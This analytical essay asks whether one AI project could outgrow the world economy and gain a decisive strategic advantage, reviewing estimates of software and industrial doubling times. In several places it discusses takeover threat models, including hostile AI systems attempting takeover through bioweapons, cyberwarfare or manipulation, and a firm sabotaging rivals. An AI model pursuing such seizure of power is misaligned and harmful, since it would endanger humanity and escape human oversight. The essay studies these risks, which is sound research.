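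Holding territory may be harder than taking it. In the comments on Kokotajlo's talk, one reader suspected that a newly conquered region uses more resources than it provides for about a generation, because it ties down troops. Kokotajlo answered that empires would never have grown if this were usually true of ruling territory, and that Cortés sent local armies against neighbouring states as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires consistently stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation.

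An AI project might escape that limit. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, lists AI solutions to loyalty problems among the things that could widen a leader's advantage. Mongol rulers had to trust ambitious relatives with armies, whereas a project could put copies of one AI system in charge of every province, if the copies really were obedient.

### GDP and the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI might decide the future. He is more interested in the "point of no return", which he defines in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He thinks that day might come years before milestones such as a doubling of world output in four years.

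Kokotajlo argues that advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Guiding a political faction from behind the scenes might take only one very capable system, which could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it would barely affect world GDP. He doesn't consider these arguments conclusive and accepts that growth could speed up first.

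Kokotajlo also argues from history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, and he thinks non-Europeans could do little by then to change who would dominate. Yet world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the EA Forum version of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already rising by 1700 and that figures for individual countries are more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, but thought most of his argument still held.

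Kokotajlo's criticism applies most directly to people who watch world GDP for signs that a takeover is near. A single project's share can rise steeply while the world total hardly moves. But if persuasion or political manoeuvring could settle the outcome, the project's share would be a poor guide too, and the doubling calculations would only give the latest date by which a fast-growing project could dominate. The point of no return is also hard to use in practice, because people might recognise it only years after it had passed. Kokotajlo is optimistic about finding better indicators than GDP, and suggests watching how widely AI progress is spread among projects and whether smaller failures give any warning.

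### Major strategic advantage

An AI system could also do enormous damage without being able to rule. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) calls this weaker position a major strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might do serious harm on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

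The system wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Sotala thinks one or two "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough, and that the level required depends on how good the world's defences are. A pathogen that would devastate a country with no vaccines might do little harm to one that could produce them in a week.

He also doubts that an AI system hostile to people would wait until it was sure of winning. If two such systems were each preparing a takeover, either might act despite poor odds, because waiting would give the other a chance to move first. Even a failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people.

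Starting share matters little for this lower threshold. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, and Russia's leaders have that ability even though Russia produces about 2 per cent of world output.

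## How fast could an AI project double its resources?

Published estimates of AI-driven doubling times range from a few days to several years, partly because they cover different things. Software can improve without new equipment, but factories, power stations and weapons take materials, machinery and time to build.

### AI research inside existing data centres

An AI company that finds a more efficient way to run its models can use it almost immediately, on chips it already owns or rents. If the models also do the company's research, halving the processing power each copy needs lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for the next improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, contrast this loop with advances in chips, which usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

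Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but think newer systems are getting close.

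Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists summarise this in a number called r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues steadily if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill calculated from historical data on three subfields of AI. If r were 1.5 and the extra researchers never duplicated one another's work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 20 per cent less time than the one before. The reduction would be about 11 per cent if r were 1.2 and 28 per cent if it were 1.9.

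Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent. The range is wide because they were unsure how much automation would speed up research at first, how fast returns would diminish, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

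Davidson also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which doesn't update those percentages but supports the possibility of a very large acceleration. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They caution that the data are limited and the models heavily simplified.

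A shortage of chips might well hold research back too. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the effect of this shortage depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which they measure with σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, and software growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. φ measures how much past progress helps further progress, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds.

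If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips limits progress and the condition becomes φ > 1, however much the extra researchers contribute. That is very demanding, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Chan and colleagues think the limited evidence rules out a software-only explosion if useful experiments need proportionally more compute as the leading models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and it is unclear how far developers could shorten or avoid these runs.

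### Why more thinking does not double the factories

Doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't add any power stations. A project could sell the extra researchers' work and use the money to buy equipment, as AI companies with fast-growing revenue already do, but someone would still have to make the equipment.

Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons to expect physical growth to start later than software growth and be slower. The first is that robot technology improves less quickly. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that AI chips double in processing power per dollar about every two years, while robot technology perhaps takes one to four years. The second is that hardware takes longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need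 years to make a million of them.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would bring that rise sooner but might not be enough to cause it. Better software could give a project a direct advantage in fields that require few new machines, such as cyberwarfare. But for a project trying to outgrow the world, the main effect of a software explosion may be that robots can run factories sooner.

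### The three stages of an industrial explosion

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Manual workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them in real time, and the AI could also reorganise whole factories around what it learned.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. The figure for worker productivity draws on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The figure for better-run firms reflects the gap between top and average firms.

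A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, but it happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The tenfold figure is also probably too high, because it comes from multiplying gains that may overlap. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers and newer machines, in which case those gains would be counted twice. Also, twice as many manual workers would not produce twice as much without more machines to use.

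In the second stage, robots take over the manual work, including making robots. A network of factories could make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

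Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value of a sector's equipment with the value the sector adds each year. American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so it would need about two years to produce the value of its equipment. They then assume that AI management could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less. The two-year figure leaves out compounding. If every new machine went to work at once, the time would fall to about 1.4 years, though replacing worn-out equipment would lengthen it again.

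Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for a second robot in five months. They think this is too fast, because robot makers would run out of existing factory space and have to build new factories within weeks. They raise the estimate to between one and two years, then roughly halve it because AI would do the office and design work that currently adds to the cost of a robot.

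Both methods give an answer of about a year, but each relies on a guess that could change it by a factor of two or more. Davidson and Hadshar describe the result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Growth would then accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. From past costs in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it took three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, each doubling would take about 20 per cent less time than the one before.

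The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Smaller objects are generally faster to build, so manufacturers would have a reason to keep shrinking their machines. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast this stage could go. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build anything complicated, so the estimate relies on animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

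They also check that robots would not run out of energy first. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, which leaves room for about thirty doublings.

The biological comparison is weak evidence about machines. A fruit fly makes only more fruit flies, and it relies on food that other organisms have produced. Nobody has built a device that copies itself as fast as a fruit fly does and can also make a ship or a chip factory. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment whose costs fell more slowly could hold back all the others.

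### Binder's calculation from industrial records

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of the second stage from much more detailed data. The estimate uses the American government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. For aluminium smelting, these purchases include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings.

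He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, and holds almost everything else fixed. Industries keep using the production methods of 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables, and nobody invents anything new. In the basic version, which he sets out in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the economy doesn't trade with anyone and reinvests all its output. In simplified notation, the problem is to find the largest growth rate g for which

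x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment and buildings that an economy growing at rate g has to add. John von Neumann worked out how to solve problems of this kind.

An economy with only one product shows why labour makes such a difference. Suppose machines worth $100 billion produce $80 billion of new machines a year after paying for materials, and $10 billion of that replaces worn-out machines. If the owners reinvest the other $70 billion, the stock doubles in about a year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as they do today, only $6 billion is left for growth and doubling takes nearly twelve years. Consuming less wouldn't help much at present, because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines, but factories that could make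 their own workers would not have this problem.

The workers would also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table shows how Binder's result changes as he adds more realistic assumptions, with doubling times calculated from his growth rates.

| Assumptions, added one after another | Doubling time at current working hours | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night |
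|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and installation take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Roughly half of output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the most difference, and it is as much a political choice as an economic one. A government in an arms race might reinvest nearly everything, while one facing elections might not. The cost of labour also matters more than Binder's essay implies. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion* such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen, even with factories running day and night.

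Energy could slow growth too. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy powered by nuclear or solar energy at projected 2030 costs would take 1.4 or 1.5 years to double, before allowing for delays or consumption. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this was not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

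Another commenter suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because their production is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He admitted that he had not investigated this in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. An average over hundreds of industries is a poor guide to whether one especially difficult industry can double every year.

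### The first doubling takes longer

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's economies are far from that. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output but would be 17 per cent of the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to that mix while keeping people's consumption at its current level.

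Binder measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. If new equipment can start work immediately, energy output first doubles after 2.4 to 4.3 years, depending mainly on how intensively factories use their equipment. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with factories running day and night, and the second takes another 2.3 years. The slow start matters most to a large country such as the United States, which needs only about 1.5 doublings to match everyone else combined and would spend most of that time on the first.

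Growth could be faster if industries also changed their methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for this, still assuming no new technology, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Factories could do without offices and other facilities that exist only for people. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine designed to last thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year.

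Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needs more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which is a good trade once robots make labour cheap. Better management adds less than Davidson and Hadshar suppose. Binder notes that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a firm can produce three times as much per worker just by using more machinery.

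Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. If an economy would grow at rate a without delays, and each new machine takes τ years to start work, its actual growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gτ). An economy that would otherwise double every four months doubles about every seven months if its machines take six months to start work. Making the machines twice as productive would raise its growth rate by only about 50%.

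All this concerns what automated industry could do if it existed. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who shared it on the EA Forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder thinks they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen.

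### How fast robot production is growing now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that yearly robot production has been doubling about every three years, averaged across the types examined. Production of humanoids had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, takes around eight years to double.

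A sudden rise in demand could raise these rates. In the Second World War, the factor by which US fighter production grew each year rose from 1.25 to 2.8. Denain and Rivière find that such shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. If the same happened to robots, production of mature types such as arms and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

Manufacturers of humanoid robots would need new factories first. With unlimited funding, they could build one in six to nine months in China, but building one takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant might take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

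The part that most limits humanoid robot production is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast spin into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times what they make now. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times after a large rise in demand. They consider it plausible that humanoid production could reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

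Reaching 10 million robots a year would still mean doubling production every six or seven months from the 2025 level. So the supply of reducers could limit the number of robots in the early 2030s without preventing very fast growth. But that many robots a year is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

The study also assumes that human managers and workers run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots building robots. So it is better evidence about the years before self-replicating factories exist than about how fast those factories could grow. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares his results with these forecasts and finds that the two are broadly similar at first. His model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year, but it doesn't include the initial wait for the first robot factories.

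### Tasks that resist automation

The main objection from economists is that production depends on many tasks, and the slowest ones limit total output. Suppose each order takes a worker one hour of design and one hour of assembly. If AI makes the design instant, the worker can complete at most twice as many orders, and can't go any faster until somebody speeds up the assembly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and argue that they would limit a growth explosion. In very preliminary results for the United States, they find that the productivity of capital has historically grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. Machines have therefore long been improving quickly without making the whole economy grow nearly as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth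 from AI automation*, also include production bottlenecks among nine arguments against a roughly tenfold acceleration in growth.

Binder replies that workers displaced by AI could move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty and all the displaced workers moved to it, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. This would work only if displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs are repairing chip-making equipment or commissioning a reactor.

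A twentyfold increase is 4.3 doublings, which is more than a country with a quarter of world output needs to reach parity, but less than half of what Anthropic needs. If people had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. This limit constrains a small project somewhat less, because it can hire people from the rest of the world long after a whole country would have run out of them.

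Binder also points out that many of the tasks people may want to keep for humans, such as babysitting and singing, aren't needed to make machines. These tasks could hold down GDP while the output of steel, drones and power stations doubled every year. This is a good answer for a project seeking military dominance, but it doesn't help when the bottleneck is a task needed to make machines. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

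### The estimates compared

The first row converts a tenfold increase over a year and a half into an average doubling time.

| Author | What doubles | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | AI does all AI research; returns stay at 1.2 to 1.9; no other bottleneck | About 5 months on average |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Physical output | AI directs human workers | One-off gain of about tenfold |
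| Davidson and Hadshar | Number of robots | Robots make robots with today's physical technology | About 1 year at first |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Number of robots | Advanced nanotechnology | Days or weeks |
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation; 2017 methods; best mix of industries; everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder | Physical output | As above, but half of output reinvested | 20 months |
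| Binder | Energy output | First doubling from today's economy, with construction delays and some consumption | 4 to 5 years |
| Binder | Physical output | Full automation; methods adapted to cheap labour; no new technology; everything reinvested | 4 to 8 months |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots made per year, all types | Recent trend | About 3 years |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots made per year, mature types | Sudden surge in demand; people run the factories | 10 to 16 months |

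## Could a single company outgrow the world?

A company with a few hundredths of a per cent of world output needs more than ten doublings to match everyone else, and it has to grow much faster than the rest of the world for nearly all of them. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether one small AI project could do this. Their posts are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the moment when an AI system's improvements to itself start to make further improvements possible and its abilities increase rapidly. Hanson put the chance that a hand-written AI program would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

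### Hanson's imaginary toolmaker

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that wants money from a venture capitalist. It has found a set of tools that are unusually useful for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help to improve other tools, but he thought the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate.

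The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart was missing a key insight. He thought good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds designing them.

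Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year, sets out the economics behind his doubts. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology affected the figures much. If an industry makes up 5 per cent of the economy, making its products free releases only about 5 per cent of the economy's resources for other uses. Hanson thought that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital much cheaper for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10 per cent of American GDP.

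Hanson makes an exception for machines that can replace people at most mental tasks. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such machines would affect almost everything. Based on how much growth sped up with the arrival of farming and industry, he thought the world economy might start to grow 60 to 250 times as fast. Since it was doubling about every 15 years, it would then double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which doesn't match his own multiples.) But he doubts that one project would have that growth to itself.

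In the debate, Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wide if early wins make later ones easier, if quality depends on a few design choices, or if the first firm to seize a resource can defend it easily. It tends to be narrow if firms buy from one another, share technical standards or find out what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He expected AI to be exceptional in this respect.

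### Why Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead

Yudkowsky argued that evolution and human thought have produced more and more complicated things, but that these two processes have themselves hardly changed. Scientists have invented better instruments and methods, but their brains are much the same as those of the first farmers. An AI system that could redesign itself would improve its own ability to design, as well as the things it designs.

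He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Progress keeps building if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. Even a tiny excess over one can be enough. In a reactor under the wrong conditions, an average of 1.0006 further neutrons per neutron is enough to double the neutron output in a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky thought that a sudden gain in computing power might push an AI system past this threshold. He imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then gets far more computing power, perhaps by renting it. Even if ten thousand times the power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system.

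The sudden gain that Yudkowsky described was easier to imagine in 2008, when AI projects were small. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Ten thousand times as much would be $89 trillion, more than the world produces in six months. Today, a leading company has already used up most of that gain, though better software could still get more out of the same chips.

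Fast improvement also wouldn't give one project an advantage if everybody else could use the results. Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay with the project that made them, because it would be hard to transfer work between AI systems with different designs. He pointed out that developers in 2008 sometimes shared raw data, but nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program.

That argument has held up badly, because leading companies now build their models in broadly similar ways. Forethought notes that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. Yudkowsky's doubt that AI would arrive as many narrow systems that could match a person only collectively has held up better. A single model today can write software, translate text and summarise legal documents.

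The two men also disagreed about how much growth was necessary. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty powers of ten in about a week. He rounded this to sixty doublings, which is one every three hours or less. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of progress up to a critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before the AI developed nanotechnology, and more growth after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the fast part took two years.

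Hanson's count of doublings is so high partly because he starts with an AI far less capable than one person. Humanity is about ten billion times larger than one person, or 33 doublings, so roughly half of his total comes before the AI can match a single person. A real company starts further along because it already has staff, customers and money. Even a team with $1 billion a year needs only about 17 doublings to match the rest of the world's output. To do that in two years, it would have to double every six weeks. Robot factories that use today's physical technology might take about a year to double, so Yudkowsky's timetable depends on something much faster, such as the nanotechnology he had in mind.

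### Christiano's ten-thousandfold gain

Christiano, in his contribution to Grace's post, argues that inventors tend to sell or lease new technologies because a technology is more useful when more people can use it. A small group that keeps one secret has to do its next round of research with few people, so larger groups will overtake it unless its technical lead makes up for its size. Countries at war have more reason for secrecy, but Christiano expects even them to share with allies until only a handful of factions are left. Grace gives the invention of writing as an example. A lone inventor might reasonably have thought that writing would greatly speed up his own progress, but he would probably still have been wrong to hoard it in the hope of seizing power.

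Christiano therefore thinks that anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. By his account, it would have to make a billion-dollar team 10,000 times as productive. Even then, the team would have produced the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion that the rest of the world produced in 2014, when he was writing. It would have needed three more doublings to catch up.

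His estimate makes more sense as a threshold for outpacing the rest of the world in research. The world spends roughly 2 per cent of its output on research and development, which came to about $1.6 trillion in 2014. A team whose work was worth $10 trillion a year would have done six times as much research as everybody else combined, even with an eighth of their output. It could have improved its technology faster than they could. But it would still have had to turn its discoveries into machines, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could have slowed the research itself.

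Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such fast progress, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

### What changes at the crossover?

Bostrom expects a jump because of the crossover, the point after which an AI system improves mainly through its own work. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a graph from Bostrom's book. The graph follows one project's AI from the level of a single person, through the crossover, to the combined ability of all humanity. The line for humanity is flat, which assumes the rest of the world does not improve.

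A simple example shows why the project might not gain much of a lead early in the climb. Suppose other people's work improves a system by 100 units a year, while the system's own work adds 10 units a year at first, an amount that doubles annually. The two contributions are equal after a little over three years, at the crossover. At the start, 91 per cent of the improvement comes from other people, and much of their work is also available to rivals, which is why Grace thinks the outside world improves about as fast until the crossover. Three years after the crossover, the system would be making almost nine-tenths of the improvement itself, and the project could keep all of that private.

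The "others" in Bostrom's definition include the project's own engineers as well as outsiders. Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level supervision is therefore a rough sign of how near it was to the crossover in August 2026. But that figure covers only work inside the company, not what Anthropic gained from published research and from the better chips its suppliers designed, so the company was probably further from the crossover than 26 per cent suggests. Its rivals might also reach the crossover at about the same time, in which case it would give none of them a lead.

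Hanson doubts that one project would pull away even after the crossover. Other people would also be using better software to write better software, so the project would gain share only if it did this much better than they did. He thinks a system with wide abilities needs thousands of good components, so there is no single place to improve its intelligence. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging it in his workshop and ordering the whole city to bow down. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson adds that a secretive project would stop others from building on its discoveries, but would also lose the income from selling them.

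One reader of the post objected that big changes can come from rearranging what already exists. Malcolm McLean, for example, transformed world trade by treating the metal container as the unit of transport, although ships, lorries and ports already existed. The example is better evidence that change can be fast than that one company can dominate, because ports, shipping lines and exporters in many countries shared the benefits.

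Hanson has kept to this position. In a later summary, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he says that a tiny team would have to beat the whole world at some mixture of innovation and theft. He thinks this sounds like a comic-book supervillain plot, and he lists fifteen arguments against it, including that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware and that few economic gains come from basic research. One commenter complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than he makes them sound, and Muehlhauser agreed.

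Another commenter on that post, the author J Storrs Hall, suggested a feedback loop that would benefit the whole field rather than any one project. Once AI visibly works, it attracts money and talent, leading to better results that attract more money. He compared this to aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris, and thought something similar was starting to happen in AI. The investment since then fits his description, as it has made the leading companies far larger but also funded their competitors.

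Some of Hanson's evidence comes from the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that most innovation consists of many small steps and a few larger ones. For example, the performance of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. He accepts that AlphaGo was a jump, but says it wasn't unusually large compared with others in the previous 70 years of computing. He says he could change his mind if somebody showed him single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or important design differences between human brains and other primates' brains.

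Even if progress consists of small steps, one company might be able to take most of them. Hanson assumes that thousands of small improvements require a large community outside the project. If Chan and colleagues are right that a single developer could one day run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, that developer would control such a community itself. It would still have few users of its own in hospitals, mines and shipyards, so it might have to sell its products to learn what goes wrong with them.

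### A monopoly with a time limit

Forethought considers how a company with almost all of the world's best thinking could get the factories to match. In its scenario, the company is the first to automate AI research, and a burst of progress puts it ahead. It then buys most of the world's AI chips, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because its software gets more value from each chip. It might also protect its lead by winning favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. Forethought thinks this monopoly could last for months or years, until another company automates its own research and gets a similar number of chips.

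During that time the firm would control close to 100 per cent of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but hardly any of its machinery. To produce more than everyone else, it would need over half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended. Buying that much would take too long even at $1 trillion a year, since the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion.

Forethought therefore supposes that the firm acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and uses it to build more. Matching the rest of the world takes 8.6 doublings. Forethought allows nine months for this, an assumption it calls generous, so the capital has to double about once a month. It thinks growth that fast is unlikely right after human-level AI arrives, when it expects physical capital to double about once a year.

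The table repeats the calculation for slower growth. Four months is the shortest doubling time that Binder estimates without new technology, and 20 months is his estimate for an economy that reinvests only half of its output. Three years is roughly how long yearly robot production has recently taken to double.

| Doubling time of the firm's capital | Time to match $400 trillion if nobody else grows | Time if everyone else grows 3% a year |
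|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 8.7 months |
| 4 months | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 months | 14.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3 years | 25.9 years | 29.7 years |

With yearly doubling, the firm's $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion after nine months, or 0.4 per cent of the world's capital. To reach parity in that time, it would have to start with almost $240 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion, its capital would have to double every 2.8 months to reach parity during a two-year monopoly, or every seven months during a five-year one.

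Growth that speeds up would also shorten the time. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, the firm would need about 4.3 years. That is half as long as with steady yearly doubling, but still several times longer than Forethought's nine months.

The firm in this example also starts much larger than today's AI laboratories. Anthropic has at most $15.7 billion of machines, buildings and similar assets, and would need to double them six times just to reach $1 trillion.

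After publishing the essay, Forethought added a note that makes it more plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The original estimate of yearly doubling was for the period just after AI reached human level. According to the note, the better comparison is with AI just after a software intelligence explosion, when physical capital might double fast enough for the company to succeed. This makes sense, since the company gets its lead from rapid software progress and would have the improved AI by the time it started to build. Much better AI could presumably also design much better robots and factories.

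However, the note doesn't give a new doubling time. One month would be four times as fast as the quickest of Binder's estimates, which already assume full automation and factories adapted to cheap labour. To close that gap, the AI would probably have to invent new kinds of machine, rather than just run existing kinds well. A software explosion might also leave rivals further behind and make the monopoly last longer. The essay concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

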